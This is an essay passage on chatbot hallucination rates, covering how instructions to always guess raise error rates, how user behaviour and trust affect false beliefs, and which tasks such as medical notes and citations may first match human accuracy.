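Instructions can change a model's error rate more than a new generation does. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% of SimpleQA questions wrongly when given only the question. When they told it that errors carried no penalty and that it should always guess, it answered 76.7% wrongly, and its share of right answers rose by only six percentage points. A user who writes "just give me your best guess", or a company that tells its chatbot always to be helpful, may therefore lose much of the improvement a benchmark shows.

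People also change what they ask, so a chatbot's overall error rate can rise even as it improves on every kind of question. Suppose that 10% of users' questions are hard, and that a chatbot gets half of the hard ones and 2% of the easy ones wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8%. If a new version halves both rates, but users respond by asking harder questions, so that 30% are hard, the overall rate rises to 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 1% = 8.2%.

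Users who trust a chatbot more will probably check it less. If 10% of answers are wrong and users catch 60% of the errors, they end up believing a false answer 4% of the time. If the error rate falls to 5% but users catch only 10% of the errors, the figure rises to 4.5%.

### Which tasks could come first

Chatbots with web search already confabulate at close to human rates on short factual questions, and ChatGPT has done better than lawyers on legal questions with definite answers. Medical notes may be the next task where software matches people. In the study where doctors and software worked from the same recordings, the software would match the doctors if it invented details about a third less often. The recordings date from 2024, and newer software may already do this, but hospitals won't know until someone repeats the comparison.

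Chatbots look much further from human rates on references if errors merely keep halving. Fewer than 0.1% of the references in leading computer science papers were bad, while Claude Opus 4.5 with search gave a faulty reference for 7% of its claims on HalluHard's research questions. Closing that gap would take about six halvings, although the 7% includes real works with a wrong detail. Developers don't have to wait for better models, because a program can check whether each cited work exists before the user sees the reference. It is harder to check automatically whether the work supports the claim, especially when the chatbot can't open the full text.

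Chatbots will probably take longest to match human rates on questions about obscure people and works. More training data won't help with a fact that nobody has written down, and search won't help with one that isn't online. In those cases the chatbot has to detect when it lacks the answer and decline, and its developer has to accept that it will sometimes decline a question it could have answered correctly.
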